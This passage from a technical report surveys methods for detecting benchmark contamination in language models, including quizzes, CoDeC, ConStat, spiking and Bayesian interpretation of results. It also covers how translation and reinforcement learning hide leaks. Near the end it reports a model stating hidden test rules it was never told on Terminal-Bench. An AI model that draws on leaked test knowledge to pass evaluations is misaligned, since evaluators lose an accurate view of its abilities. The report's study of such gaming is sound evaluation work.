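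Models also favour certain answer positions, so the quiz has two stages. In the first, the original text is absent and all four versions have synonyms. This shows which positions the model rarely picks. In the second, the auditor puts the original text in each of those positions in turn and takes the highest share of correct choices as the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects this for chance:

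lower estimate = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where *pₒ* is the upper estimate and *pₑ* is the share of times the model picked the same position in the first stage.

On 100 training items from AG News, a set of news articles, GPT-4 never chose options B, C or D when the original was absent. When the original was present, GPT-4 chose it 88 times in position B, 80 times in position C and 75 times in position D. The estimate is therefore 88%, with no correction for chance.

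In a controlled test, Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 items from a dataset of meeting summaries and then ran quizzes with different mixtures of seen and unseen items:

| Share of quiz items seen in fine-tuning | Quiz estimate | Items recited |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% to 87% | 1% |
| 50% | 46% to 49% | 0% |
| 0% | 0% to 3% | 0% |

Testing for recitation missed almost all of the exposure. The low estimate for unseen items suggests that the model was not picking the original simply because it reads more naturally than the versions with synonyms. However, the exposure came from recent fine-tuning, which tends to leave stronger traces than pretraining.

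The quiz estimated that GPT-4 had been exposed to 56% to 57% of HumanEval, compared with about 25% in OpenAI's report. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that their design does not overestimate contamination, but taking the highest result from several positions pushes the estimate up. GPT-4 also wrote the synonym versions it had to distinguish from the original, and the controlled test did not include GPT-4. The difference could equally reflect exposure that OpenAI's search for 50-character strings missed. The quiz detects only exact wording, so it could miss a model's exposure to paraphrased items.

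### CoDeC

A different signal comes from showing a model other items from the same benchmark. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe a method called CoDeC. It first measures the average log-probability of an item's tokens on its own, then measures it again with another item from the dataset placed before it. The contamination score is the share of items that become less probable:

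score = (number of items with log p(with example) < log p(alone))/(number of items).

An example from the dataset should help a model that hasn't seen the dataset by showing its style and format. If the model trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall of the memorised text. The score is the percentage of items that the example makes less probable, so 850 of 1,000 items gives a score of 85%.

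The team tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. These figures are for whole datasets, so they can't be compared with the results for individual texts above.

The unseen datasets all appeared after the models' training cut-offs, which raises the same concern as with WikiMIA. Many also differed in kind from the seen ones, which included large parts of the Pile. A fine-tuning experiment partly addresses these concerns, because training on a dataset raised its score above 90% whether or not the model had been trained on it before.

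CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text as well as exposure to particular items. After a Pythia model was fine-tuned on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on altered versions of MMLU raised the score on the originals too. CoDeC can therefore detect some leaks that searches for exact wording miss, but it can't show which items leaked or whether any did.

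Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating scores above 80% as a warning and comparing moderate scores across models. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, for example when their items are so varied that seeing one helps the model little with another. When the team tested more than 40 recent models on popular benchmarks, most scored well below 80%.

### Translation can hide the exposure

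Most of these methods look for traces of a text's exact wording, so a leak in another language can escape them. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open models on English training questions, adding Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of MMLU's test questions. They then ran the test in English:

| Model | English MMLU score without translations | With all translations |
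|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Min-K%++, a later version of Min-K% Prob, had AUCs of only 33% to 44%. It clearly failed to detect the leak, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from the leaked questions, because models that received more translations also had more practice with multiple-choice questions. Adding translations of questions from outside the test would have shown how much that practice contributed.

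Abbas and colleagues propose asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model gives the same answer in all three. Random guesses among four options would match 6.25% of the time. Qwen's agreement rose from 9.0% without exposure to 79.9% when it had seen half of the translations. But a model that understands all three languages well would also give matching answers often, and so would one that always chose option A. The researchers therefore treat high agreement as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof of exposure.

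### Reasoning training can weaken the signal

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested whether the second stage hides benchmark leakage from the first. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary training data plus half of the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model. They then applied GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, using only clean questions.

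The table shows the averages over the six benchmarks. "Loss" measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own responses to a question. LiRA also uses a reference model for comparison and assumes the auditor can access data like the training data.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| AUC of loss | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Score of the contaminated model | 47.2% | 45.6% |
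| Score of a model trained without the leak | 38.4% | 40.5% |

Wang and colleagues report that 7.14 points of inflation remained after reinforcement learning, but that figure compares the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with the clean model before it. When both models have had the same reinforcement learning, the gap is 5.0 points, down from 8.8. The leak's effect on the score shrank too, but more than half of it remained, while detection became much harder.

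After a longer training run of 156 steps, loss, Min-K% and a similar method performed close to chance. The results on individual benchmarks are less reliable than the averages. For example, LiRA's AUC rose on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, but that result compares only 15 seen problems with 15 unseen ones.

The team traced the effect mainly to clipping, a step that limits how far a training update can change the probability of a response. They argue that clipping reduces the influence of unusual successful responses, which are more common on unseen questions. Typical responses then have more influence on training, and those to unseen questions have more room to become probable, so the gap between seen and unseen questions closes. In an experiment that supports this explanation, the AUC of loss fell to 61.3% with clipping but was still 73.3% without it. Four more rounds of ordinary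 fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak either.

The team also took models that had already learned to reason and fine-tuned them on leaked questions with worked reasoning, as the last stage of training. Scores rose sharply, but almost every detection method did about as well as guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, much as training on half of the MuSR mysteries improved accuracy on the other half. A method that compares seen and unseen items therefore has little difference to detect.

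### What each audit needs and what its result means

| Audit | Access needed | What a positive result means | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram search | Training data | The data contains some of the item's wording | The searched data has no close copy, but may have reworded or translated ones |
| Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities and comparable unseen texts | The model finds the text unusually predictable | Very little, especially if the text appeared only once or twice |
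| Order test | Token probabilities and the published order | The model trained on the items in that order, if the order is arbitrary | There were few copies, or the items appeared in another order or wording |
| Data Contamination Quiz | Written answers | The model recognises the exact wording | The model did not recognise the wording, but may have seen the item or a paraphrase |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | The model trained on the dataset or very similar material | Heavy training on such material is less likely, though a few leaked items could go unnoticed |

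Developers of closed models often don't provide the token probabilities that three of these methods need, so outsiders can use only the quiz and similar tests of recall. When an auditor can run several methods, their results may differ without contradicting each other. For instance, Soofi S's training data contained paraphrased GPQA questions. The order test would probably have found nothing, while CoDeC might have flagged the benchmark as familiar.

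## What an audit shows about a model's capability

When an audit finds test items in a model's training data, that is evidence that the model was trained on them. It takes separate evidence to show that this training raised the model's score, and separate evidence again to show that the model lacks the capability the test is meant to measure.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, the Baidu model that wrote out HumanEval problems in order, illustrates the difference. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that it also wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems and their final answers with none of them in its input, which is very strong evidence of exposure. The model scored 91.2% on GSM8K, but only 17.2% on the paper's "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every recited problem as wrong.

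The 74-point difference does not measure how much exposure inflated the score, because the model might have solved many of the recited problems anyway. It earned the other 17.2 points on the remaining 19.9% of the test, so it solved about 86% of the problems it did not recite. If it could do equally well on the recited problems without having seen them, exposure added only about 5 points. But the 86% may be inflated too, since a model can train on a problem without reciting it later.

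Exposure can also leave a score almost unchanged. Wei and colleagues simulated MMLU tests in which 30% of the questions had appeared in the training text 64 or 256 times. When those were questions the model would have found easy anyway, the score was off by only about half a point. An inflated score also doesn't show that a model can't do the task. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points on GSM1k, but the model still solved half of the new problems.

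### How likely exposure is after a positive result

Suppose that 20% of benchmarks are contaminated, and that a detector flags 60% of the contaminated ones and 5% of the clean ones. Of 1,000 benchmarks, 200 are contaminated, and the detector flags 120 of these. It also flags 40 of the 800 clean ones. A flagged benchmark therefore has a 75% chance of being contaminated. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

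P(contaminated | flagged) = (0.60 × 0.20)/(0.60 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.12/0.16 = 0.75.

The detector leaves 840 benchmarks unflagged, and 80 of them are contaminated. A negative result therefore still leaves a 9.5% chance of contamination.

Both results depend on the share of benchmarks that are contaminated, which is usually unknown. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes a detector that converts its evidence into a probability of contamination by assuming a starting probability of 50%. With that assumption, a positive result in the example would mean a 92% probability of contamination instead of 75%. An auditor who reports such a probability should state the starting probability used.

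Detectors also differ greatly in how much they catch. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on 11 open models with known training data. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Min-K% Prob caught 13% of the datasets the models had seen, CoDeC caught 70%, and the paper's own method, which needs only the model's written output, caught 89%. The table shows the results of applying Bayes' rule to a range of cases, all with a 5% false-alarm rate.

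| Contaminated to begin with | Caught by the detector | Chance of contamination after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 39% | 2% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 20% | 13% | 40% | 19% |
| 20% | 89% | 82% | 3% |

The 5% false-alarm rate may not hold outside such experiments. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models and got the right result in only 201 of 335 cases. In one experiment, CoDeC flagged the test splits of four text collections for all four model sizes, although the models had trained only on the training splits. If a detector flags everything, a positive result does not change the probability that a model has seen the test data.

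Even when a model recites a benchmark item, it may not have memorised it. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that receives one sentence can write the other without having seen it. Each of the four models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* produced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande in this way, including two that recited little else.

A negative result could mean that the benchmark is clean or that the audit was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of exposed items that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting, at a 5% false-alarm rate:

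smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49/(e√m).

Here *m* is the number of items, and *e* is the difference between the average detector scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. In an experiment with a small model and four copies of each item, *e* was about 1.0 for exact copies and 0.7 for paraphrases. An audit of 1,000 items would then detect exposure only if the model had seen at least 8% of them as exact copies, or 11% as paraphrases. Exposure to the answers alone had no measurable effect on the detector's score, so adding more items would not help detect it.

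The formula overestimates the chance that a small audit will detect exposure. It did so in all nine settings where the team could test it properly. An auditor who reports a negative result should therefore also report how much exposure the audit could have detected, preferably based on a trial run.

### ConStat: measuring the effect on the score

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) measures score inflation without first establishing whether the model saw the benchmark. It defines contamination as artificially high performance on a benchmark that does not carry over to similar tests, whatever the cause. A model that saw every item but gained nothing is therefore not contaminated. Contamination can also occur without the model seeing any items, for example when someone picks it from thousands of versions because it happened to score well.

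The method compares the suspected model with a set of reference models on the original benchmark and a similar reference test. Its estimate is

δ = S − H(R),

where *S* is the suspected model's score on the original benchmark, *R* is its score on the reference test, and *H* is a curve that converts reference scores into expected original scores. To fit the curve, the team ran 20 reference models on both tests and added a model that guesses at random. They paired the best score on one test with the best on the other, the second-best with the second-best, and so on, then drew a smooth curve through the pairs. This is a form of score linking that doesn't require the logistic formula.

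In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so δ is 35 points. The paper repeats the calculation many times with random selections of the models and test items to estimate how much of such a gap could be due to chance.

The reference test can be a reworded version of the benchmark, a set of new items in the same style, or a different benchmark for the same skill. A lower score on the reworded version suggests that the model depends on the exact wording. If the score drops only on new items, this suggests that the model has learned the old problems well enough to recognise them when they are reworded.

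Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had deliberately fine-tuned on benchmark items. ConStat detected 98.4% of the models when it used new items as the reference, and 89.1% of those trained on the original wording when it used reworded items. Because the researchers had leaked only half of each benchmark, they could compare ConStat's estimates with the actual difference in accuracy between the two halves. The estimates explained 94% of the variation in that difference. However, the difference would not include any gain that spread to the unseen half, as in the MuSR experiment.

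The team also tested released models, again using new items as the reference. The three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard each scored about 9 points more than expected on GSM8K. Mistral 7B scored 39.0% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than expected. Llama 3 70B scored almost 7 points more than expected on ARC-Challenge. These models are now old, but the results show that ConStat can detect moderate effects without access to training data.

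ConStat assumes that the reference models' scores are not inflated. If all the models gained equally from exposure, δ, its estimate of inflation, would be zero. It also assumes that the benchmark and the reference test require the same abilities. With MathQA as the reference test, Phi-2 appeared to have 36 points of inflation on GSM8K. The team suspects that the answer format caused this, because GSM8K lets a model work through a problem, while their MathQA test required it to choose an answer immediately.

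An auditor who tests many models will also find some gaps by chance. *MathConstruct* (2025) applies the same kind of comparison to 12 models and reports a gap of 4.0 points, give or take 3.6, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The gap was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models. If 12 clean models are tested independently, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

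### Inflated scores and unchanged rankings

Inflated scores do not necessarily change which model ranks higher. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed ConStat's results for 47 public models on four benchmarks. Rankings on the original and reworded items had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect large changes, because a model deliberately fine-tuned on GSM8K's test items fell 17 places on the reworded problems.

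Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises the public models' scores by similar amounts. The data support the claim about rankings, but the comparison can't detect a gain shared by all the models, so it doesn't show that one exists. It would also miss gains that persist after rewording.

Rewording benchmark questions can also make scores look inflated when they are not. On HellaSwag, models that had not been deliberately exposed to the benchmark scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items, because the new wording made the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng had to subtract this drop to estimate the effect of exposure.

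### Correcting a score with planted test items

Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" the training data, which means planting some test items in it at known rates and keeping others out. After training, the developer knows which of these items the model saw and can use them to calibrate two predictions about every item *i* on the test:

- *p*ᵢ is the probability that the item was in the training data, based on how probable the model finds its text.
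- *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure, based on how confident another model is in the correct answer.

If *y*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score for *n* items is

(1/n) · Σ [pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ].

Suppose the model answers a question correctly, but there is a 90% chance that it saw the question in advance and a 40% chance that it would have solved it without having seen it. The question then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer.

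The team tested this with two 8-billion-parameter models from the Hubble experiments, only one of which had been trained on planted test items. The other model's score was the clean score that the correction should recover. The table shows the typical error in percentage points for simulated 500-question MMLU tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked. "Flagged items dropped" uses ConTAM's rule for choosing the threshold.

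| Leaked questions | No correction | Flagged items dropped | Correction by spiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 |

When leakage is heavy, spiking works very well if the leaked questions are random. It makes the score less accurate if they are easy, and if they are hard it halves the error to about 15 points. Much of this error comes from the second prediction, which tends to underestimate the model on easy questions and overestimate it on hard ones.

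A simpler version uses only the first prediction and gives less weight to items the model probably saw. It needs only about 10 planted examples and reduced the error from 13.1 to 6.4 points under heavy random leakage. The second prediction needs several hundred examples. Developers may not have to plant items from every benchmark, since planted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well for the simpler version.

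Real corrections would probably be less accurate, because the simulation covers only exact copies and removes the small random differences between two training runs. The method also requires the developer's cooperation, and an outsider would have to trust that the developer planted the items as described.

### When the flagged items are easier

The table's row for easy questions shows how comparing flagged with unflagged items can mislead. Exposure had hardly changed the score, but dropping the flagged items produced an error of almost 15 points.

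The earlier ConTAM example had the same weakness. A model got 80% of 400 flagged items right and 60% of the other 600, which gave an estimated gain of 8 points. If the flagged items were easier and the model would have got 80% of them right without having seen them, the real gain is zero. If they were harder and it would have got only 40% right, the real gain is 16 points.

Flagged items may be easier than unflagged ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, also warns that a detector which examines how the model processes both the question and the answer may pick up whether the model can solve the item. It would then flag items partly because the model does well on them, which would make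 the comparison with unflagged items circular.

A comparable clean model can help separate difficulty from exposure. Suppose it gets 75% of the flagged items right and 60% of the others. The flagged items are then 15 points easier, which leaves only 5 points of the suspected model's 20-point difference to attribute to exposure. Since 40% of the test was flagged, exposure added about 2 points to the total score. In LeakScale, Singh avoids this problem by comparing each task with itself, but that requires control over what the model trains on.

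### Calling a contaminated model incapable

Evidence of contamination weakens the case that a model has a capability, but it does not show that the model lacks it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Verified, including the faulty tests and the models' ability to reproduce some fixes. It concludes that the score measured, to a material degree, training configuration and quirks of the test software. This is a fair objection to using the score as proof of ability. But OpenAI did not measure how much exposure raised the scores, and the faulty tests it found could reject correct solutions, so the findings can't show that the models would fail at similar work.

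The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show why a second test is needed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports its scores on 89 programming tasks and on versions of them with changed requirements or starting code. The model solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the modified tasks. The drop is a reason to doubt the first score, although the changes may also have made the tasks harder. The model still solved most of the modified tasks, so the drop is poor evidence that it cannot program.

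Spiesberger and colleagues take a similarly moderate view of soft contamination. They write that benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow), not that they are illusory".

### Taking a clean audit as proof of general ability

Even if a model has never seen a test, its score applies only to the tasks, prompt, tools and limits used. SWE-bench Pro scores changed by more than 10 points when evaluators loosened the limits or used different agent software. A company whose staff use other tools can't assume it will get the same results.

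Angulo and colleagues found that only 13% of the documents they reviewed gave the elicitation budget, which is how much effort or computing the evaluators used to get good answers from the model. They also distinguish five types of contamination and argue that a private test set addresses only one.

A test with no leaked questions can still closely resemble a model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need to reason through several steps to solve another such question, while the second can largely complete a familiar pattern. Neither has seen the new question, so an audit for leaked items could correctly clear both.

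### What would support a capability claim

A claim that a model can reason or program well covers far more situations than one test can include. *Measuring what Matters* describes how psychologists check such claims. Scores should agree more closely with other tests of the same ability than with tests of unrelated abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) discusses a stricter version, in which researchers first use a theory to specify how the ability should relate to others, then check whether the scores follow that pattern.

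Agreement between benchmarks means more if different people built them from different material and in different formats. HumanEval and HumanEval+ share their questions, so good results on both are close to one piece of evidence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimated underlying capabilities from results on many benchmarks. These estimates predicted scores on other benchmarks better than a method based on model size did. A capability estimate that predicts results on a test it wasn't based on is more informative than a high average on the tests used to produce it.

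The evidence should also include new problems that require the ability in an unfamiliar form. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. For more ordinary tasks, evaluators can write new problems after the training cut-off, test their difficulty on people, and vary the wording and format. If the model does well across these variations, its success is less likely to come from memorised answers or practice on a single format.

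Evaluators can examine how the model reached its answers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden test rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. These counts come from an automatic judge and include only rules that were missing from the instructions and earlier tool outputs. In one task, the model considered correcting a measurement further but decided against it because of an instruction that the task did not contain. The hidden test accepted the result, so the score alone would not distinguish this case from an ordinary success.

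Some such cases are ambiguous. Kimi also listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a piece of choral music, but a model could have learned typical vocal ranges from music textbooks. A model may also use something it remembers without mentioning it, so an absence of suspicious statements does not show that it worked out its answer. Evaluators can check further by changing a fact that the written solution depends on and seeing whether the model changes its answer accordingly.
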